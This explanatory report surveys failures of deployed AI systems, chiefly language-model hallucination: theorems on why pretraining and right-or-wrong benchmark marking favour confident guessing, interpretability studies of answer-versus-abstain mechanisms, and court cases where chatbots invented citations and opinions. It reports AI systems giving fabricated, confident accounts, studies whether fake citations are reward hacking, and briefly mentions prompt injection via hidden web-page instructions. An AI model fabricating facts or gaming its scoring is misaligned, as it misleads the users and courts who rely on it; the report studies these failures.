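# How deployed AI systems fail: false statements, biased recommendations, brittle automation and interacting systems

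## What counts as a failure of a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system is one that a company or public body has put to real use, such as a chatbot that answers customers, a program that ranks job applicants or a car that drives itself. Such systems fail in four broad ways. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, state falsehoods with confidence, and lawyers have filed court papers with citations that a chatbot invented. Systems that score or rank people recommend against some of them because of their group, as a lawsuit over job-screening software alleges. Automation breaks in conditions that its builders did not test, as when driverless cars stalled in the street. Systems that each work properly can also fail when they interact, as the pricing programs of two online booksellers once did.

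Nobody intends these outcomes, which separates them from misuse, such as a fraudster cloning a voice, and from attacks, such as hiding instructions in a web page so that a chatbot will carry them out. Intention is a standard way of sorting the causes of AI harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository that records who or what acted, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened. If an email assistant mistakes an ordinary sentence in a customer's message for a command and deletes a file, that is a failure, but the same weakness in the software allows an attack if the customer planted the sentence for that purpose.

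### The model and the system around it

A model is the product of training. For present-day AI, it consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and an architecture, the fixed procedure for using those numbers to compute an output from an input. A system is one or more models plus an interface and whatever connects the parts. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) proposed these definitions in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* after reviewing more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and finding the boundary between the two terms very unclear.

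Under one test, an element belongs to the model if the system needs it to compute an answer, training changes it, and it usually stays fixed after release. Parameters meet these conditions, but a user's question is only input. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, can change the answers a great deal, but it contains no parameters and so belongs to the system. Recital 97 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act makes a similar distinction, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

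The distinction between a model and a system matters because a sound model can be part of a bad system. Suppose an airline connects a good language model to last year's fare table. The chatbot will quote wrong prices, and retraining the model would not help. A Chinese court made the same distinction in a case over AlienChat, a chatbot application that produced obscene material. It found the developers at fault because the parts they had added around the model had led it to produce that material.

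An AI system can include people. Under a 2019 definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose wording many AI laws borrow, software that computes a credit score is a complete AI system only when combined with something that acts on the score, which may be the bank employee who approves or refuses the loan. Sun and colleagues point out that this may differ from what most people understand by an AI system. The definition is still more useful for studying failures, because harm often occurs through the actions of a person who had the chance to stop it.

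An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, towards a goal. A family might ask an agent to arrange a week at the seaside, and it would search for hotels, compare trains, write to a landlord and pay the deposit. The family is the agent's principal, the party it acts for. "AI agent" has no legal definition in the EU, but in its guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission says an agent will typically count as an AI system because it contains a model and has an interface.

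### From a score to a decision

Many AI systems, both old and new, are predictive classifiers. The model learns from past cases with known outcomes and gives each new case a score, often an estimated probability between 0 and 1. The model is well calibrated if its scores match how often the outcome occurs, so that, for example, about 30% of borrowers who score 0.3 later fail to repay. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, and the system then treats cases above it differently from cases below it.

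A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom would fail to repay. At a risk threshold of 0.5, the system refuses 80 people, 50 of whom would default. It misses the other 50 defaulters, a false negative rate of 50%, and wrongly refuses 30 of the 900 good payers, a false positive rate of about 3%. If the lender lowers the threshold to 0.3, the system refuses 200 people, 80 of whom would default. The false negative rate falls to 20%, but 120 good payers are refused, or about 13%. The model is the same in both cases, but the choice of threshold reflects a human judgement about which mistake is worse.

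Thresholds also determine what counts as a failure in places where few people look for them. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers label chatbot answers as right or wrong to test error detectors. A common method scores how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. One group accepted answers that scored above 0.3 and another required more than 0.5, so the first group would label an answer that scored 0.4 as right and the second would label it as wrong.

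Designers often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. For example, a gym that wants to reward its fittest member might count visits. Even if the count is accurate, the prize could go to someone who comes every day just to use the sauna.

A model may also be used in conditions unlike those it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. For example, a bird-identification app might be trained on summer photographs from Spain and then used at a feeder in Finland in January.

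Human checking is the usual remedy for both problems, but it is less effective than it looks because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it. A cashier who can tell a mango from a papaya presses "accept" on a mango because the camera above the scale suggested papaya. Mistakes can also reinforce themselves through a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its own later input, directly or through another system. A music service puts a song on its front page because many people played it, many people then play it because it is on the front page, and the next week's figures seem to justify the choice.

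### Language models and hallucination

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run huge amounts of text through a language model and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). To produce an answer, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model learns to approximate the examples of fluent language it is given.

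Later training turns this predictor into something people want to talk to. Developers tune it to follow instructions and then to give preferred answers, for instance by having people compare two replies and adjusting the parameters to favour the better one. Sun and colleagues note that this makes the model less representative of its original training text, since it produces far less offensive language than a random sample of that text would contain. No one at either stage checks every sentence the model might later write.

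A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. The alternative is an abstention, where the model gives an answer such as "I don't know" instead of guessing. Some authors use the word "hallucination" more broadly; Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include content that contradicts itself. The most damaging confusion, though, is between a statement that is false about the world and one that is unfaithful to a document the model was supposed to follow. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original article says the regulator approved it in 2019. That summary is both unfaithful and false, which is why the two are easy to confuse.

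Valjakka and colleagues separate them formally. They treat an answer as a set of claims. By the faithfulness criterion, an answer fails if the reference does not support every claim in it. By the factual criterion, it fails only if some claim contradicts the reference, or is specific enough to check and turns out untrue. Suppose the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the reference answer is just "Jane Austen":

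| Answer | Fails on faithfulness? | Fails on fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | No | No |
| Jane Austen, who published it in 1813 | Yes | No |
| Jane Austen, who published it in 1850 | Yes | Yes |
| Charlotte Brontë | Yes | Yes |

The criteria give different results in the second row, where the answer adds something true that the reference lacks. Calling that addition a hallucination is a mistake in a quiz, but it may be right in a summary of a patient's notes, because a reader expects the summary to contain only what is in the notes.

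Conversely, an answer can be faithful to its source document but false when the document is wrong, as when a chatbot repeats an outdated refund rule from the company handbook. Because the factual criterion counts any contradiction of the reference as a failure, it also wrongly fails an answer that corrects a mistaken reference.

### Errors and incidents

An error is a wrong output or action. An incident is an event in which the use of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Most errors never become incidents. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for a poet's birthday, get the wrong month and soon forget it.

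Incidents can also happen when every component works as designed. A clear example from before modern AI is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, described in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). The lander's legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during descent. The software treated these signals as touchdown, as its engineers had been told to expect, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and software both worked correctly, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

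Checking whether a system departed from its specification is too narrow a test of failure. Dulac and colleagues trace most software-related accidents to requirements that misunderstood what the software should do in some circumstance. A better test is whether the system serves the purpose for which people use it. By that test, a hiring program that reproduces its employer's past preferences exactly as specified can still have failed.

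Investigators of AI agent failures should likewise look beyond the agent's last wrong step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats the agent's error as the immediate cause of an incident, and attributes that error to design choices and context, including the tools available to the agent. If an assistant deletes the wrong folder, the investigator should also ask who gave it permission to delete folders.

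Definitions of an AI incident differ on how much harm they require. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and calls an event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm an AI hazard. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The EU's AI Act requires reporting of "serious incidents", which Sidhu and colleagues interpret as generally meaning that harm has occurred. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also covers some kinds of deception by a model that raise the risk of catastrophe, even if no one has yet been hurt.

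A driverless car that stops just short of a pedestrian would therefore count as an incident in the database, a hazard under the OECD's definition and probably not a reportable event under the EU's rule. The wider definition, which includes near misses, is better for studying failures because a near miss often has the same causes as an accident and differs from it by luck. Its drawback is that the database requires only an allegation, so an entry does not establish that the AI system was to blame.

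### Two senses of "emergent"

People often call such failures emergent, a word with a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense, a failure is emergent if no designer wrote it in and it appeared through training, use or interaction. This is close to how the word is commonly used in writing on language models. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), it tends to mean either an ability that nobody explicitly trained for or a sudden jump in performance. A well-known example of such a jump is three-digit addition, on which models with 6 billion and 13 billion parameters scored 1% and 8%, and a model with 175 billion scored 80%. Krakauer and colleagues think most of what is called emergent in this literature has little to do with emergence in any technical sense, and that the word "learning" would usually suffice, though they concede that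 no single definition of emergence is accepted.

In the strict sense, a failure is emergent only if no component shows it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* illustrates the idea with ant colonies and flocks of birds, whose behaviour comes from interaction and is not found in any single ant or bird. A software failure can be emergent in this sense without "strong emergence", a term philosophers reserve for wholes with fundamentally new causal powers. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the strict sense to groups of AI agents, studying collective failures that arise from interaction and that nobody could predict from any one agent in isolation.

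All four kinds of failure are emergent in the loose sense. False statements are emergent only in that sense, since a single language model will produce them when questioned alone. The same is true of most biased recommendations, because a single ranking program will show any skew that depends on the applicant's group when given two applications that differ only in that respect. Some skews are harder to classify because they grow only as the program's past decisions are fed back to it as data. Brittle automation is usually emergent only in the loose sense as well, since one car on one unfamiliar road is enough to produce a failure. It is emergent in the strict sense when the fault lies between two sound parts, as in the Mars lander, so the classification depends partly on whether the vehicle or its parts are treated as the component.

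Failures among interacting systems are the kind that meets the strict sense. Either bookseller's pricing program might have looked sensible for years if run against ordinary competitors. An exception is correlated failure, in which several systems fail on the same cases because they share data, components or methods. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the O-rings off all three oil plugs. Each engine would have failed even on its own, but the shared cause removed the protection of having three.

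With enough time and the right cases, a tester can in principle find a loosely emergent failure by examining one component, but no amount of such testing is enough to find a strictly emergent one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends putting all the agents in a controlled environment, configured as they will be in use, and letting them interact over many rounds, because these failures often take time to develop and tests of single questions and answers will generally miss them.

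## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

Pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, even if the training text contains none. The tests developers use to compare finished models then reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave this account in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026 after OpenAI released a first version in September 2025. Their mathematics about pretraining is sound, given its assumptions. Their argument about incentives is plausible but rests on more indirect evidence.

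In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude suggested an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none answered "I don't know".

### From writing text to judging it

Training text contains falsehoods, and models repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text to show that errors would appear anyway. They argue that a model that wrote only valid statements could also be used to recognise them, because it would have to give valid statements high probabilities and false ones low probabilities. If nothing in the training data makes it possible to tell true statements from false ones, a model trained on that data can't avoid writing some false ones.

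The formal version begins with all the plausible texts on some subject, divided into valid texts and errors. An "is it valid?" test mixes the two. Half of its items come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are errors picked at random. The language model takes the test through a simple rule: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise it counts as an error. Theorem 1 links the result to the share of errors in what the model writes:

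error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid texts, and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

The factor of two comes from the two mistakes the rule can make. First, it can accept an error. The model writes any such error with a probability above 1/E, but the error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it is at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test. Second, the rule can reject a valid text. Suppose that valid texts making up 30% of the training distribution fall below the threshold. Because valid items are half of the test, rejecting these texts adds 15 percentage points to the rule's error rate. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of what it writes also falls below the threshold. Nearly all of that 30% must be errors, because there are at most V valid texts below the threshold and each has a probability of 1/E or less.

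That last step depends on calibration. δ is the gap between the share of the model's output that it assigns a probability above the threshold and the share of the training text that it does. Pretraining should make this gap small. If it were large, multiplying every probability above the threshold by the same factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would improve the model's predictions of the training text. Training tends to continue until such easy improvements run out.

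A badly calibrated model can avoid errors without violating the bound. For example, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. If the training text nearly always gives an answer, δ for that model is close to 1, so the right-hand side of the inequality is negative and the theorem does not guarantee any errors. Theorem 1 therefore proves that a model cannot both match its training text in this statistical sense and avoid errors on matters where it cannot tell true from false, not that every language model must hallucinate.

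### Facts that appear only once

Some facts can't be worked out from a rule, so a language model has to have seen them somewhere. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out, 1977. By contrast, a model can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without ever having seen the two numbers together.

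For arbitrary facts like the date, Kalai and colleagues can estimate how many errors to expect. In their set-up, each question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of the other answers. Each training example either gives that answer or says "I don't know", which always counts as valid. They base the estimate on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data.

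Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, matter because they indicate how many facts the data missed altogether. This idea goes back to Alan Turing, and it applies even if a model remembers every singleton. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, 20 of them of species that appear in the log only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the log is then about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday examples in the training data are singletons, about 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model never saw.

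On those people the model can do no better than chance. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses a neat trick. Since nothing in the training data bears on an unseen birthday, one may as well imagine that somebody draws the true date by lot after training has ended. Any rule for accepting or rejecting dates then misclassifies half of the relevant test items on average, and the factor of two in Theorem 1 turns that half into the whole share of unseen facts. The result is Theorem 3, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

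error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and the 2 above it counts the two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". N is the number of training examples, and the term containing it accounts for chance in which examples the training data include.

Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, each person has 364 possible wrong dates, and the model is perfectly calibrated and trained on 100 million examples. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.0055, and the third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.0146. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. Theorem 3 also gives an upper bound. A simple learner that memorises every answer it has seen, and picks a date at random when it answers about anyone else, is perfectly calibrated and errs at most about 20.1% of the time in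 this example. The singleton rate therefore almost entirely determines the idealised learner's error rate. The lower bound is only this high with a lot of data. It falls to about 8% with a million examples and disappears with 10,000.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, controlled how often each fact appeared in training to test how the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once, affects false output. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the theory, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration also rose.

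Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models worse calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training data. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tried. This is good evidence that the calibration term in the bound matters in practice. However, the data were small and artificial, even in the experiments with modern language models, which they fine-tuned on short biographies. The paper's reviewers were Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who had proved the bound it tested.

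### Country capitals and invented references

Models rarely get a country's capital wrong. Capitals appear repeatedly in the training text, so the singleton rate is close to zero and Theorem 3 gives a negative, and therefore uninformative, lower bound on the error rate. This removes one reason to expect wrong answers but does not guarantee correct ones.

The argument so far does not readily explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. A published article is usually listed in many places, such as its author's web page, a CV, a publication server and the reference lists of other articles, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and point to another cause, which is that neural networks store such information poorly. Unlike a database, which keeps each title next to its author, a network spreads all of them over the same parameters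 and may join the author of one article to the title of another.

Theorem 4 covers errors that come from a poor model. For a question with C possible answers, only one of them right, and no option to abstain, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that a model of that kind can reach. One example is a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence beginning with "He", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" each time. The previous two words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model cannot distinguish them and is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Current models have a similar weakness in counting the letters of a word, because they process text as tokens rather than letters.

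Kalai and colleagues suggest that the explanation applies to references, but they ran no experiment on how models store titles. Later work suggests that the way people ask for citations also matters a great deal.

### Why guessing wins on a test

Techniques that developers apply after pretraining have reduced hallucination substantially. Kalai and colleagues think that marking schemes help to explain why it persists.

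On most tests, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model whose best guess has probability p of being right scores p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even at 1%. Kalai and colleagues prove the general version: under right-or-wrong marking, abstaining never maximises the expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

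"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that only one of ten influential tests, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that it gave very little. WildBench has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a reply with made-up facts.

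Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that guesses over one that abstains. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini looks better. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy on the original test had come from abstaining and not from knowing less.

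The traditional remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so guessing pays only if p exceeds

t = L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 75% and 90%. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty. The right penalty varies by question, since a made-up acronym does much less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and stating the penalty lets the model adjust its threshold.

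In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They tested each model on its own and with a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives accuracy under ordinary marking, then the average score when the question stated a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Score with stated penalty, no check | Score with stated penalty, with check |
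|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to about 9%, but it also lowered its accuracy by ten points. Under ordinary marking, a developer who cared about accuracy would therefore leave the check out. With the stated penalty, it improved the scores of all four models.

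Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself, not from announcing it. When Kalai and colleagues deducted a point for each error without telling the models, the check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the penalty did change how the models behaved, in some cases a lot, and raised Grok 4's score without the check from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models adjusted too little. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

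### What happens in later training

In the SimpleQA experiment, a more careful system scored lower on accuracy than a less careful one. This does not show that ranking models by accuracy caused them to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise for accuracy scores when they choose data and methods. This is likely, but their paper does not measure it.

The link is more direct in reinforcement learning, a form of later training that rewards some outputs over others, because the reward is often right-or-wrong. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on teaching models to abstain, cites an experiment by Wei and colleagues (2025) in which a three-way reward reduced hallucination by 19.1%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that Yin and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems made models more prone to "tool hallucination", a failure to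 abstain when no suitable tool is available, even though the training involved no tools. The same problem appeared when a prompt merely switched on step-by-step reasoning, so the reward cannot be the only cause.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested twelve versions of three models, taken from successive stages of training. The models were Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and OLMo 2, with 13 billion. Each version answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine, some on well-known works, some on real but rarely cited ones and some on works that do not exist. An answer counted as fabricated if any citation in it was invented or did not support the claim. On the rarely cited works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% in the final models.

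Much of this apparently strong evidence against later training reflects how rarely pretrained models cite anything. Only 5.3% of the pretrained OLMo 2 model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% for the final version. The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on rewards. Most of the rise came at the first stage after pretraining, when developers train the model to imitate example answers, and fabrication then levelled off through the stages that use preferences and rewards. Nor did it rise more steeply for rarely cited works than for well-known ones, as Naboulsi had predicted.

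The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. When the question asked for at least two citations, the fabrication rate in models with later training rose from 34% to 74%. The rate was 28 points lower than that when the prompt asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Asking for references therefore increases fabrication, and the extra length explains only part of the increase. Naboulsi describes the reward's role as "possibly, but not proven", because a model that was just following the instruction to cite would behave the same way. Settling this would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. Naboulsi also points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes without separating them experimentally.

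### Inside the model

Other research examines what happens inside a model when it answers a question it should have declined. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity associated with a particular concept, then strengthen or suppress them to see whether the output changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that indicate whether a model recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film. Altering these features could make a chat model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it did not. The features were found in the model before its chat training, which suggests that chat training uses a mechanism that already existed.

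In 2025 researchers at Anthropic worked out more of this mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. The model wrote "pickleball" when it continued the sentence as ordinary text, but as a chat assistant it wrote that it was sorry and had no definite record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever the model acts as an assistant. For a famous name such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress them, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-entity features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes made the answer sound unsure.

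This suggests how a false answer can arise without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features, which was enough to prevent a refusal even though the model could not recall a paper of his. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The mechanism uses name recognition as a sign that the model can answer, which is not always true. The account is incomplete. Many interventions had to be far stronger than the model's natural activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

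*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The tests included questions with no known answer, passages that lacked the answer, and puzzles with a necessary document removed. Just before a model wrote its first word, the researchers measured how far the score of the most likely word for beginning an answer exceeded that of the most likely word for beginning an abstention. This margin predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. It tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some internal signal that something was missing. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

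To find what determines whether a model answers or abstains, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of the models' components, the attention heads and MLP sublayers, without changing the models' parameters. A median of 5.2% of the components mattered for this decision. Those that promote answering tend to sit in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention in later ones, where they often fail to reverse the earlier lean toward answering. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold lowered the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised wrongful abstention on answerable ones from 32% to 42%. Even a thousandfold amplification did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions.

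The components' roles are less distinct than those labels suggest. Removing the components that promote answering made the models answer more often, because they lost much of their ability to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These findings also don't fully match Anthropic's. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusal appears to be the default until the model recognizes a name, whereas in the ten open models the push to answer builds up first and the push against answering comes late. The difference may come from the models or from the questions, since an unfamiliar name is a different problem from a passage with a missing fact.

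A model can also go wrong on a question it has the knowledge to answer. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the correct answer was Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues think "Warner Bros. Records" is so strongly tied to Clapton in the training text that the association outweighs the clue that rules him out.

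To test the idea, they neutralised single keywords in questions about scientists by replacing the model's internal representation of the word with an average one. This could sharply shift the model's preference between two candidates, but about as much in correct answers as in wrong ones. Strong associations are therefore normal, and an error occurs when an association favouring the wrong candidate outweighs the others. They also further trained versions of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Ministral-3 on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people, varying how often a fact true of both people in a pair appeared with each one. The more often it appeared with one person, the more the models favoured that person when a question mentioned the fact. The effect was large in Ministral-3 and small in Llama-3.2.

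Distracting associations account for a larger share of errors on some tests than on others. Tong and colleagues attributed 35% of the errors on their test about scientists to a distracting association and 43% to missing knowledge. On TriviaQA, a general quiz, they attributed only 11% to distraction, and the largest group, 48%, to the model's firmly held false beliefs. They sorted errors by different rules on different tests, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the results make a single internal cause of hallucination unlikely.

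### How far the theory reaches

The theorems of Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text has no errors, that questions come from the same source as the training examples and, for arbitrary facts, that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues reasonably expect more errors where these assumptions fail. Their assumption that facts are unrelated to one another is more doubtful. It suits birthdays, but a model can often make an informed guess about someone's nationality or profession from other things it has read. An earlier bound (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) also relies on unseen facts being alike. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without such an assumption, that bound becomes uninformative once there is enough training text.

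The assumption fails most clearly in science, where some untested ideas are much more promising than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues use this to argue that facts seen only once in training have a benefit, because a true discovery is also a statement absent from the training data. They trained models on data with different rates of these singletons, and the models trained on more singletons correctly proposed more new materials and DNA modifications. If each untested idea a model proposes has a 50% chance of being true, the model will produce, on average, one falsehood for every discovery. A model that stated only what was in its training data would avoid these falsehoods but make no discoveries.

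Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated penalties have a practical weakness, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Someone who asks about a drug dose, for example, does not specify a penalty for a wrong answer. The model has to infer the stakes from the question, and a test that states them does not measure that ability.

The theorems set no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot. Theorem 1 still holds after later training, but its lower bound on errors becomes uninformative if that training disturbs calibration, and Kalai and colleagues say that well-behaved models *should* be poorly calibrated in this sense. GPT-5-mini's many abstentions on SimpleQA show that a released model can avoid a large share of the guesses it might otherwise make. The theory explains where the tendency to hallucinate comes from, but how much of it remains in a given product has to be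 measured.

If a model uses search to look up a birthday and reads the right page, it no longer matters how often the date appeared in the training text. But some birthdays are not on any page, and right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess about those. A model may also misuse what it finds. Nguyen and colleagues observed models answering from passages that did not contain the answer. Naboulsi cites reported fabrication rates of 17 to 33% for commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before they answer.

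## Where have false statements by AI done harm?

The best evidence of harm from false statements by AI comes from the courts, where opposing lawyers look up citations and judges put their findings in writing. Evidence from customer service and medicine consists mostly of single cases. In news and science, researchers have counted large numbers of errors, but they seldom know who relied on them.

### Invented cases in court

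The first case to become widely known was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The passenger's lawyers had trouble finding federal precedents through their limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists at least six nonexistent decisions cited in their filing, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

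In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith and punished them for defending the fake cases after the challenge as well as for citing them.

False citations can harm clients as well as lawyers. Another New York federal judge decided a case against one side as a sanction for filing citations that AI had made up. He then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports. In another case, a filing included police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

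Most of the people caught are not lawyers. Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected cases in the United Kingdom. When it reached 100 entries in October 2026, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributed 64% of them to people or companies representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. The other 18% were mixed or unclear. These shares do not show that lawyers are more careful, because nobody knows how many people in each group used AI.

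### Judges, prosecutors and an arbitrator

In July 2025, Henry T. Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order listed eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including people and organisations, and attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it. It also cited declarations from four people who may not exist. The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order, but the corrected version still cited a nonexistent case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

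Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on an early draft, which then reached the public docket without the usual review. In October 2026 an appeals court set aside the longer-lasting injunction he had since issued and ordered the case moved to another judge, partly because of these errors and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. The court did not rule on whether the law was constitutional, so the parties still had no answer 15 months after the first order.

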